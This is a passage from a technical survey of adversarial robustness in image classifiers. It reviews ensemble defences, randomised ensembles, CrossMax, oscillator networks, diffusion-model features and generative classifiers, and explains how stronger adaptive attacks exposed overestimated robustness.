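Ensembles without any diversity training are a useful baseline. Grefenstette and colleagues averaged two Wide ResNets that differed only in their random starting weights, and attacked them at 8/255. After 20 PGD steps the pair kept 38% accuracy, compared with 9% for a single network. After 500 steps the pair was down to 2% and the single network to 4%. The ensemble made the attack converge more slowly but was no more robust. The transferred examples described earlier were already a sign of this, because they cut the pair's accuracy to 22%, well below the 38% it kept under the 20-step white-box attack.

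ADP also appeared robust because the attack used to test it had not converged. The original evaluation measured 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255, using ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% when they ran the attack three times per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original along the boundary between classes. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the images that were still classified correctly reduced it to zero. The original results already gave a reason for doubt, because at a budget of 0.02 ADP appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained model, by 30.4% to 27.8%.

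The output-code ensemble reportedly kept 57% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). It also kept nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, a clear sign of masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues traced this to unnecessary functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. Accuracy fell below 20% when they removed these functions and attacked the margin between classes, and below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five starts for each.

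EMPIR took even less work to break. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 PGD steps against that average, using an approximate gradient for the low-precision parts. They knew the average was an imperfect target, since a majority vote fails when just two of the networks are wrong, but the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

The later methods mainly resist transfer attacks. Alam and colleagues built adversarial examples against a separate ensemble of three ResNet-20s and tested them on several defended ensembles. The perturbation budget was 0.07, more than twice the usual.

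| Three-member ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity training | 93.11% | 1.57% |
| ADP | 92.99% | 3.08% |
| GAL | 91.22% | 7.64% |
| DVERGE | 91.73% | 9.68% |
| PARL | 91.09% | 15.65% |

PARL loses about two points of clean accuracy but makes a real gain under this threat model. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that its white-box robustness is "still quite low", because the members still have weaknesses that a white-box attacker can find. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, similarly criticise GAL. They say it was designed to resist black-box attacks, and that aligning gradients is unreliable on high-dimensional images and hard to extend beyond two members.

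The white-box results in *DVERGE* are also low. Its three-member ensemble kept 10.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.02 and 2.2% at 0.03, which is just under the usual budget. Its five-member ensemble kept 19.0% and 5.2%. The same experiments also showed signs of masked gradients in ADP. At 0.02, an eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% under the white-box attack but only 0.4% under a transfer attack, which should be the weaker attack.

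Even these low figures may be too high. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that the leading attacks of the time could not reliably evaluate ensembles trained to reduce transfer. It introduced an attack that reweights each member's gradient. This helps in the 90° example above, where equal weights leave all three members barely correct, but dropping member 3 and concentrating on the other two makes the majority vote wrong.

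### Choosing a member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one network at random for each prediction instead of combining all the networks' answers. The attacker can't know which network will classify the image, and the defender runs only one. Rafael Pinot and colleagues proposed a two-network version in 2020. It still uses adversarial training for the first network, then trains the second on adversarial examples made against the first. The method appeared to add about 15 percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

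That figure came from running PGD on the average loss of the two members. This is EoT with an exact average, since there are only two random choices. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. In their simplest case, the two members are linear classifiers with opposite weights, so their gradients can cancel and stop PGD from making progress. But a large enough perturbation in either direction would fool one member and make the ensemble wrong half the time.

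Their replacement, ARC, handles the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that the ensemble picks most often.
2. Treat that member as linear around the current image, and find the closest class boundary and the shortest direction to it.
3. Add enough of this direction to the current change to cross the boundary if it is within reach, and scale the result to the allowed size.
4. Keep the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.
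5. Go on to the next member, and repeat the whole cycle with the updated image.

For linear classifiers that all start out correct, ARC provably finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced the measured accuracy of a pair of ResNet-20s trained by Pinot's method from 61.1% to 40.7%. The first network alone scored 45.7% under PGD and 42.4% under ARC, so adding the second network made the defence slightly worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same pattern with five network designs and on four datasets, including ImageNet. Running PGD with ten random restarts did not reveal the problem. Measured accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%, because the change with the highest average loss doesn't always fool the most networks.

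In a test of three DVERGE networks, each chosen with equal probability, every network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others, so the training had greatly reduced transfer. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss but only 14.9% under ARC.

If the members were diverse enough that every change could fool only one of the three, the ensemble would still be right about 60% of the time. An accuracy of 14.9% means that the three members give only about 45 correct answers out of 300 on 100 attacked images. A majority vote needs two correct answers per image, so it would get at most 22 of those images right. Changes that fooled several members at once were therefore common, even though examples built against one member rarely worked on another.

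### When the members have some robustness of their own

Combining networks can still help if the members already resist attacks. Grefenstette and colleagues trained a two-member ensemble on PGD-style attacks against its averaged output, as if it were a single network. It kept 52% accuracy after 500 PGD steps with perturbations of up to 8/255. Two networks adversarially trained separately and then averaged kept 47%, as did one wider network of about the same total size, and a single adversarially trained network kept 44%. Most of the robustness came from the adversarial training, and combining networks added a few points.

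Jonas and Evans obtained a similar benefit with proofs. They trained each member on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using a mathematical bound on the effect of every allowed change. Diversity helped by dividing a hard task among members that could each do part of it well. In one pair, one network protected the even digits and the other the odd ones. A single network trained to protect all digits had a certificate for 72.7% of test images. Averaging two specialists raised this to 78.1%, and averaging ten raised it to 85.6%.

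Qian (2021), in *An Ensemble Approach Towards Adversarial Robustness*, takes the division further by using 17 small networks to tell 4s from 9s, dividing the training images among them so that every pair of a 4 and a 9 appears together in exactly one network's training set. Each network's output can change by no more than the image does, measured in ℓ2 distance. Training simulates the worst case by shifting this output, so it needs no attacked images. Individually the networks classified only 66.8% to 92.9% of clean images correctly, but together they reached 99.1%.

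The ensemble treats each output as evidence against one of the two labels. It adds evidence from separate parts of the training data but uses only the strongest where the parts overlap, so one sufficiently confident network can sometimes determine the ensemble's answer whatever the others output. Qian proved this for images of one class. Similar conditions usually hold for the other class but have no proof.

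The full classifiers have at least one network for each pair of classes and many for the hardest pairs, for a total of 104 networks for MNIST and 107 for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images.

| | MNIST, ℓ2 distance 2 | Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2 distance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| Robust accuracy under four attacks | 70.0% | 54.5% |
| "Provable" robustness, assumed bound of 0.7 | 36.9% | 28.2% |
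| Provable robustness, guaranteed bound of 1 | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial training: clean / robust accuracy | 98.7% / 69.8% | 85.2% / 62.2% |

The 36.9% depends on an unproven assumption. The design guarantees that each network's output changes by at most 1 for every unit of change in the image, and this bound guarantees robustness for only 2.1% of MNIST images. Qian gets the higher figure by assuming that the output changes by at most 0.7 per unit, because the attacks were consistent with this for almost every image. Even so, attacks succeeded on 0.2% of the MNIST images that count as safe under this assumption.

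The measured 70% may also be too high. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.2% under PGD but 81.5% under an attack that uses no gradients, which is a sign of masked gradients. Qian tried to overcome the masking by starting another attack from examples built against a smoother version of the ensemble, and the 70% includes the results of that attack.

Qian tested the design only on these two datasets, but the results suggest why photographs would be harder. Some of the smaller tasks were still too difficult for a single restricted network. In telling pullovers from coats, the ensemble was 39.6% accurate under attack, while adversarial training reached 53.6%, though its clean accuracy was lower. The design also needs one network per pair of classes, which means 45 networks for ten classes, 4,950 for CIFAR-100 and 499,500 for ImageNet, before splitting up the difficult pairs.

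## Can the design of a single network make it robust?

Each network added to an ensemble increases the computation needed to run it, and a white-box attacker can often fool several members at once. A single network that was robust by design would avoid the extra computation. Two recent designs seemed to achieve this, with accuracy under AutoAttack close to or above that of the best adversarially trained networks. One lost most of its reported robustness when other researchers attacked it. No independent group appears to have published an attack on the other, but its designers' own tests show that its main reported figure is too high.

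### One network as its own ensemble

People see an object over many moments, while their eyes make tiny involuntary movements and most of the scene is blurred. A classifier normally gets one sharp picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that this difference is part of the reason why networks are so easy to fool. They gave their network several degraded copies of each image at once:

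1. Keep one copy of the 32 by 32 image at full size, and shrink the others to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4.
2. Add random noise to each copy, enlarge it to 32 by 32, and add noise again.
3. Shift each copy by up to three pixels at random, and slightly change its contrast and the strength of its colours.
4. Stack the four copies, so that the network receives 12 values per pixel instead of three.

They started with a ResNet-152, a large network already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its first layer with one that accepts 12 values per pixel. They then trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for a few more epochs (passes through the training images), using very small weight updates. With larger updates, the network could still reach good clean accuracy but had little robustness.

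The design also uses the network's middle layers. A deep network normally classifies an image only from its last layer of features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's features. When they attacked the final output of a ResNet-152 at 8/255, the classifiers on most earlier layers still usually gave the right answer. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected layers at a similar depth.

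The layers of a single network therefore seemed to have different weaknesses from one another, unlike separately trained networks. But each of these attacks targeted only one layer, so the results don't show how hard it is to fool many layers at once. The low transfer of attacks between DVERGE networks was misleading for the same reason.

### How CrossMax combines the layers

If the network simply averaged the layers' scores, an attacker could raise one layer's score for the wrong class so far that it outweighed all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to prevent this. They took the idea from auctions in which the second-highest bid sets the price, so a single extreme bid has little effect. The rule has three steps:

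1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score. Its favourite class now has a score of 0 and the rest are negative.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that the class now has in any layer.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest of the resulting scores, and choose the class for which this number is largest. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose a network has five layers and three classes, and an attack on a picture of a cat has made only the last layer misclassify it. Each cell below lists the scores for cat, dog and ship in that order.

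| Layer | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 0, −2, −1 | 0, −2, 0 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, −1 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 1 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, −3 |
| 4 | 6, 2, 1 | 0, −4, −5 | 0, −4, −4 |
| 5 | 2, 14, 0 | −12, 0, −14 | −12, 0, −13 |
| **Third highest** | | | **0, −2, −3** |

The average of the original scores is 4.4 for dog and 4.0 for cat, so the last layer alone would make the network output "dog", while CrossMax outputs "cat".

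CrossMax can also combine separate networks, using the median in step 3. With ten ResNet-18s attacked at 4/255, accuracy was 22%. It was 4% without the two subtractions and zero when their order was reversed.

### The evidence for robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their models, built without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the "rand" version of AutoAttack, at the usual perturbation size of 8/255. The records for adversarially trained models at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best figures come from a combination of three networks, and a single network did less well on CIFAR-10.

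| ResNet-152 version | CIFAR-10: clean / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 89.17% / 41.44% | 65.70% / 25.00% |
| Same, with layers combined by CrossMax | 87.14% / 53.12% | 65.71% / 46.29% |
| Multi-resolution input, three checkpoints combined | 91.06% / 67.97% | 66.63% / 47.66% |
| Three networks, each with its layers combined | 90.20% / 71.88% | 67.71% / 48.16% |

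The CIFAR-10 results in the table come from only 128 test images, so the 71.88% accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points. That figure also appears to be the accuracy when the network classifies the attacked images a second time. The accuracy recorded during the attack was lower, at 68.75%. The gap was larger for the single network with combined layers, which scored 43.75% during the attack and 53.12% afterwards. This is probably because the network's output is random, and AutoAttack's software counts an image as a success if it fools the network once, even by chance.

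The third row of the table is suspicious in hindsight. Its three "checkpoints" are copies of one network, saved after each of the last three epochs of training. They should be nearly identical and share almost all their weaknesses, yet combining them raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41% to 68%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called this somewhat surprising. CrossMax may simply have made the attack less effective.

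They had two arguments that the robustness was real, and the more striking one came from pictures. They started with a plain grey image and took 400 gradient steps to make the network assign it to a chosen class. An ordinary network produces what looks like noise, but theirs produced recognisable objects. When they changed a photograph of a pear into an "apple", with a budget of half the brightness range, the attack drew an edge that divided the pear into two apples. They proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically make sense to a person. The pictures also seemed to rule out masked gradients, since following the gradient evidently produced recognisable features.

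The other argument came from removing part of CrossMax. In a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced the last step with a plain average, and robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They reasoned that accuracy would have fallen much further if CrossMax had only been masking gradients. But they tested each version only against attacks on that version, and did not try the images that fooled the averaging version on the CrossMax version.

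### The attack that broke it

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained new networks with the defence's released code and attacked 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the figures published with the code.

Two checks suggested that AutoAttack was missing adversarial examples. The first was a plot of the loss around an image, which was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made the loss much smoother, but a large dip remained that could trap an attack. The second was the test with planted errors described by Zimmermann and colleagues. The original evaluation passed it only 60% of the time, whereas a sound attack should pass at least 95% of the time.

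They then built a stronger attack one change at a time. Each of the three rows directly below PGD includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random runs (EoT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
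| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separate attack based on APGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while generating the attack images. Those images still had to fool the real network, which used CrossMax.

The five-layer example shows why this helps. Cat's final score stays at zero as long as three layers rank it first, so its gradient is zero. Dog's final score of −2 comes only from layer 1, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the other layers, although the attacker needs at least three layers to favour dog. The plain average has a gradient for all five layers, even though the network uses a different rule.

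The separate APGD-based attack also used the averaging copy, with 100 gradients per step. Averaging more gradients brought no consistent improvement. The attack started with three times the allowed budget, then dropped to twice the budget and finally to the allowed budget, so that it could search for a promising direction before the limit became tight.

A small amount of robustness may remain, because an ordinary network would score at or near zero. But even the adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier, a much smaller network, kept 49% under PGD. Zhang and colleagues tested single networks. They did not test the combination of three that scored 72%, because the larger models and their training code were not public. The combination relies on the same random inputs and CrossMax rule, so the same approach would probably work against it.

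The attackers also made a mistake. In their first version, from 2024, they ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be several times too large. Stanislav Fort found the bug, discussed the defence with them and commented on the write-up. All the figures here come from the corrected version of February 2025, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from their PGD attack to disk and checked them with a separate program.

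They still found the gradients readable. Some of their successful attacks make visible sense, such as one that adds dog-like features to a cat, but others look like noise. Readable gradients are therefore poor evidence of robustness, and an earlier defence, ME-Net, had already shown the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues still think the multi-resolution idea is useful for visualising what networks have learned and for generating and editing images. It also produces adversarial examples that transfer to commercial models such as GPT-4.

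AutoAttack has failed in other cases too. Boytsov (2025) built randomised ensembles to exploit its weaknesses. One ensemble, containing adversarially trained networks, scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10, far above the leaderboard record of 75.28%. An adaptive attack reduced its score to 18.2%.

### Networks made of oscillators

The other design changes the network's basic units. A unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design called AKOrN, in which each unit is a vector of N numbers with length 1. Because the length is fixed, only the vector's direction can vary, and it turns in response to the units connected to it.

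The design adapts Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of how connected oscillators fall into step, as fireflies do when they flash together. In the original model, oscillator i has an angle θ_i that changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i).

Here ω_i is the oscillator's own speed. A positive J_ij pulls oscillator i towards oscillator j, and a negative one pushes it away. AKOrN uses a version for vectors and repeats it a fixed number of times:

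Δx_i = Ω_i x_i + Proj(c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j)

x_i ← (x_i + γΔx_i) / ‖x_i + γΔx_i‖.

The matrix Ω_i makes the vector rotate on its own, and c_i pulls it in a direction that depends on the image or the previous layer. Proj removes the part of the pull that points along x_i and keeps the sideways part, which turns the vector. Dividing by the length resets it to 1. Training sets the connections J, the rotation Ω and, in the original design, the step size γ. After the last update, the layer forms weighted sums of its vectors and passes on information about the lengths of those sums. These lengths stay the same if all the vectors rotate together, so only the vectors' relative directions matter.

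Suppose two such vectors lie in a plane, 60° apart, and pull on each other with J = 1 and γ = 0.5, with no other influences. The sideways part of each pull is sin 60°, or about 0.87. Multiplying this by γ gives about 0.43, which turns each vector about 23° towards the other and shrinks the gap from 60° to about 13°. The hoped-for robustness would come from the same effect in a large group, where neighbours might pull back the few vectors disturbed by a small change to an image.

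On CIFAR-10, a convolutional AKOrN with two-dimensional vectors had 88.91% clean accuracy and 58.91% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaged gradients. A version that also used attention, in which the strength of the connections depends on the image, had 91.23% clean accuracy and 51.56% under attack. A similar network with ordinary repeated layers instead of oscillators had zero accuracy under attack. Miyato and colleagues also trained ResNets on images with random noise, another way to make a network less sensitive to small changes. The best of these had 25.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 64.9% for an AKOrN with about the same clean accuracy.

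### Pretraining by prediction

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, which appeared in September 2026, adds a stage of training without labels. Habibi and colleagues call the combination Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). Its pretraining method, X-PhiNet, teaches the network to predict its own features for one version of an image from those for another:

1. Make two randomly altered versions of a training image.
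2. Run both through the oscillator network to get features z₁ and z₂.
3. Use a small extra network to turn z₁ into a prediction h₁ of z₂, and z₂ into a prediction h₂ of z₁.
4. Use another small network to turn these into predictions y₁ and y₂ of z, the features of the original image. A slowly changing copy of the oscillator network supplies z.
5. Update the networks to improve the predictions, then move the slow copy's weights 1% of the way towards the new ones.

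In its basic form, the loss for one image is

L = −½[cos(h₁, z₂) + cos(h₂, z₁)] + ½[‖y₁ − z‖² + ‖y₂ − z‖²].

The first part rewards predictions that point in the same direction as their targets, and the second penalises the predictions' distance from the original image's features. Training treats the targets as fixed, so it improves the predictions instead of moving the targets towards them.

After 400 epochs, Habibi and colleagues keep the slow copy, add a classifier and train for another 400 epochs with labels. Neither stage uses attacked images. The network has three blocks of oscillators, each updated three times. The vectors normally start in random directions.

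| Network, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack-rand, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN, N = 2 | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| OPL, N = 2 | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| OPL, N = 4 | 92.06% | 0.03% |

The 76.63% is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, OPL scored 50.44%. Both figures are above the records for adversarially trained networks, 75.28% and 44.78%, but those networks were tested with the standard AutoAttack instead of "rand".

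Pretraining did not help the ResNet, so the apparent robustness depends on the oscillators. It also depends on the pretraining method. In early experiments, a similar method, SimSiam, led to 74.80% after 400 epochs of pretraining, but another, BYOL, led to only 46.15%, well below AKOrN with no predictive pretraining.

### A weaker attack did better

Habibi and colleagues offer some evidence that the attacks worked. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.80% with ten steps to 76.10% with 100, so adding steps produced more adversarial examples. Square Attack was less effective than the white-box attacks, as expected, and left accuracy at 81.81%.

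The transfer attack gave the opposite result. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below its score under AutoAttack-rand. A white-box attacker can build these images too, so OPL's accuracy against one is at most 70.59%. That is below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with adversarial training. It is also below the 71.29% of the best earlier randomised defence in Habibi and colleagues' comparison, a defence OPL had appeared to beat by more than five points.

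A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign of masked gradients. This one did so even though its source model, a ResNet-50, is very unlike OPL. The white-box attack must have missed many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues accept that AutoAttack-rand did not find the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

AKOrN scored 67.05% on the same kind of transferred images, slightly above its white-box score, as expected. Pretraining therefore added only 3.54 points under the transfer attack, compared with 11.65 under the white-box attack. Part of the larger gain may come from gradients that are harder for the attack to follow.

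Randomness is not the main cause. In the appendix, Habibi and colleagues report a two-dimensional network that ran without random choices. It had 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% under the same attack, about the same as the randomised networks. Averaging gradients over several runs has no effect for such a network, because every run is identical. The standard AutoAttack would be a better test, but they do not report results for it.

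### Why two dimensions and not four?

Miyato and colleagues had already found the collapse at N = 4 in AKOrN, where a four-dimensional version had 93.51% clean accuracy and zero accuracy under attack. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional vectors can only rotate within a plane, so their neighbours keep them closely synchronised and an attack cannot move individual features separately. Four-dimensional vectors would have enough freedom of movement for an attack to get around this constraint.

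Masked gradients in the two-dimensional network would also explain the difference, and an experiment by Miyato and colleagues makes this explanation plausible. They removed only the Proj step from a two-dimensional AKOrN. This changes only how far each vector turns, because the network still rescales every vector to length 1. Yet clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%, and accuracy under attack fell from 64.9% to 0.1%.

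The two-vector example shows how this could matter when the pull is five times stronger (J = 5). With Proj, each vector turns by about 65° and overshoots the other, so the gap grows from 60° to 70°. The vectors then keep swapping sides and never line up. Without Proj, each turns by about 44°, the gap shrinks to 28°, and the vectors soon settle. If something similar happens in the full network, nine rounds of overshooting could give the loss many small ripples that send PGD in the wrong direction. Miyato and colleagues saw noisy oscillators at N = 2, whose directions kept fluctuating between updates. This is only a possible explanation, because two vectors are much simpler than a trained network.

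Two known kinds of attack could test whether the two-dimensional network is really robust. The first would build adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network, which is easy to attack and has nearly the same design, so they should transfer better than examples from a ResNet-50. The second would keep Proj when running the network but leave it out when computing the gradient, as in BPDA. If either attack reduced accuracy far below 70%, the network's robustness would be mostly an illusion. If both failed, the explanation by Habibi and colleagues would look much stronger. Neither paper reports these tests.

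The apparent robustness is also unstable. When Habibi and colleagues used five updates per block instead of three, clean accuracy fell to 65.36% and accuracy under attack to 54.05%. Elsewhere in the appendix, two training runs with the same listed settings had accuracies under attack of 75.85% and 30.13%. The less robust run had higher clean accuracy, at 89.61% compared with 87.91%. The small spread among the five main runs therefore understates how much the result can vary.

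Miyato and colleagues also present readable adversarial images, made with a budget of 64/255, as a strength of AKOrN. After the failure of "Ensemble everything everywhere", such images should be treated as weak evidence of robustness. Results on ordinary image damage such as blur, fog and noise are more reliable, because they involve no attack that could fail. Across 15 kinds of damage, OPL averaged 82.61% accuracy and AKOrN 80.69%. The improvement is real but small, and it does not show how either network would do against a determined attacker.

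### Borrowing features from a diffusion model

A less unusual option is to take features from a network that has already learned to remove noise. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) does this with diffusion models trained without labels. The method adds a chosen amount of noise to an image, runs the diffusion model once, and takes the features from one of its internal blocks. A small classifier, or "head", then learns to label the image from those features, while the diffusion model's weights stay fixed. The head is either a single linear layer or a single attention layer, which can weigh features differently depending on the input.

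More noise generally made the classifier harder to attack but less accurate on clean images. Noise can hide a small adversarial change, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. In one series on CIFAR-10, increasing the noise from step 10 of the diffusion process to step 90 reduced the attention head's clean accuracy from 88% to 73% and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 2% to 39%.

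They tested several heads with a range of attacks. In the table, the basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without the random start.

| Head and noise level, CIFAR-10 | Clean | BIM | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, step 10 | 81% | 63.14% | 60.64% | 59.55% | 4% |
| Linear, step 30 | 77% | 53.16% | 49.19% | 40.93% | 5% |
| Attention, step 50 | 81% | 31.18% | 34.05% | 33.40% | 46% |
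| Attention, step 90 | 73% | 36.94% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56% |

The head in the last row has a robust accuracy of at most 36.94%, the accuracy it kept under BIM. Yagoda and colleagues highlight its 56% under AutoAttack, but that figure is too high, because APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, left only 44.38% on its own. The random noise added to each image may explain the difference, if AutoAttack accepted images that fooled the classifier only once. The linear heads, by contrast, looked robust under PGD but fell to 4% or 5% under AutoAttack.

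On ImageNet, a linear head had 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% under ten-step PGD, while an attention head had 74.3% and 39.0%. Yagoda and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget, and their CIFAR-10 results give reason to doubt their ten-step attack. On CIFAR-10, the attention head from the last row had 73.79% accuracy under that attack, slightly above its clean accuracy. An ordinary vision transformer had 52.04% accuracy with ten steps but only 0.27% with 20.

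They present the method as a low-compute option that is less robust than adversarial training, and their CIFAR-10 results support at most that claim. Both kinds of head use features from the same frozen model, and there is no obvious reason an attention layer would resist attacks. The gap between 5% and 56% under AutoAttack may therefore reflect how well the attack worked more than how robust the features are.

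## Are classifiers that model each class harder to fool?

The classifiers described so far learn to tell classes apart, and an attacker only has to push an image across the boundary between two classes. A generative classifier, which picks the class under which the image is most probable, ought to be harder to fool. This worked fairly well on handwritten digits, but on photographs generative classifiers have either been inaccurate or relied on features from an ordinary network. The most impressive recent result on photographs comes from a weak test.

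### Bayes' rule with two classes

Suppose a single number x describes the shape of the animal's head in a picture. It averages −0.3 for cats and 0.3 for dogs, and in both classes it follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. If cats and dogs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(dog | x) / p(cat | x)] = log p(x | dog) − log p(x | cat) = 2 × 0.3 × x / 0.15² ≈ 26.7x.

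At x = 0.1 the log-odds of "dog" are 2.67, so its probability is about 93.5%. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the same two classes would learn almost the same formula, so Bayes' rule adds no robustness by itself.

The two kinds of classifier differ on strange inputs. At x = 3 the formula gives 80, which makes "dog" practically certain, although 3 is 18 standard deviations away from the average dog. An ordinary classifier has no way to notice this. The generative one also has p(x | dog), which is only e⁻¹⁶² times its peak value, so it can reject the image. Or it can limit its confidence by adding a small constant η to every class's density:

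p(y | x) = [p(x | y) + η] / Σ [p(x | y′) + η].

With η = 10⁻¹⁰, the answer at x = 0.1 hardly changes, while at x = 3 each class gets 50%.

This protects the classifier only if adversarial examples are unusual in the same sense. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, call this assumption the "off-manifold" conjecture. It holds that adversarial examples lie far from the manifold, the thin region of image space that real images occupy. Justin Gilmer and colleagues had challenged it in 2018, using an artificial dataset of points on spheres.

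### Correct densities are not enough

A second feature shows what can go wrong. Suppose a measure of fur texture averages −0.01 for cats and 0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and varies independently of head shape. It separates the classes exactly as well as head shape does, but on a much smaller scale. The formula becomes

log [p(dog | x) / p(cat | x)] ≈ 26.7 × shape + 800 × texture.

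The weight on each feature is proportional to its average divided by its variance, so texture gets 30 times the weight of shape. For a typical cat, the weighted sum is −16. If an attacker raises both features by 8/255 (about 0.031), the sum rises to 9.9 and the probability of "dog" exceeds 99.99%. The classifier makes this mistake even though it models both classes perfectly.

Rejecting improbable images would help here. The altered cat's head shape is still 3.8 standard deviations from the average dog's, and its texture now overshoots the dog average by 2.3. The squares of these distances sum to about 20, whereas a real dog's typically sum to about 2. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. With that many independent features, the sum for a real dog would average 3,072 and routinely vary by 78 either way, so an extra 18 would be within the normal variation.

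A generative classifier can be robust if the classes differ mainly in ways that are large compared with the changes an attacker is allowed to make. This is true of handwritten digits, where turning a 4 into a 9 takes a visible stroke of ink, but it is much less clear for photographs.

### Computing the probability of an image

Nobody knows the real p(x | y) for photographs, so a network has to learn it. The early deep generative classifiers used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which treats each image as the product of its class y and a list of hidden numbers z. These latent variables might capture pose or lighting, though no one labels them. One network, the decoder, gives the probability p(x | z, y) of an image for a particular z. The probability under the class as a whole is an average over every possible z:

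p(x | y) = ∫ p(x | z, y) p(z) dz.

This integral is too large to compute. Almost every z gives a hopeless match to the image, so random sampling would rarely find the few that matter. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q(z | x, y) of likely values. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and this gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

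log p(x | y) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z, y)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image from the proposed z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the proposals are from the usual distribution of z. Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound. To classify an image, the program computes either the bound or a more accurate estimate from several samples of z for each class, then picks the class with the highest value.

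The ELBO is lower than log p(x) by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution of z and the correct one, so an attacker can lower it by making the encoder less accurate. Suppose z has a standard normal distribution and the "image" is a single number, z plus noise with a variance of 1. If x is 2, the correct distribution of z has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and log p(x) is −2.27. If a tiny change to x moves the encoder's mean from 1 to 3, the ELBO drops by (3 − 1)² / (2 × 0.5) = 4, although the image is about as probable as before. If this happens only for the correct class, a wrong class can win even though the image looks no more like that class than before.

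### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

Analysis by synthesis, a method published by Lukas Schott and colleagues in 2018, avoids relying on a vulnerable encoder. They trained a separate VAE for each of the ten MNIST digits. To classify an image, the method tries many values of z in each VAE, improves the best by gradient descent, and picks the digit whose VAE best recreates the image. It also uses the small constant η described above, so that an image unlike any digit gets roughly equal probabilities for all ten.

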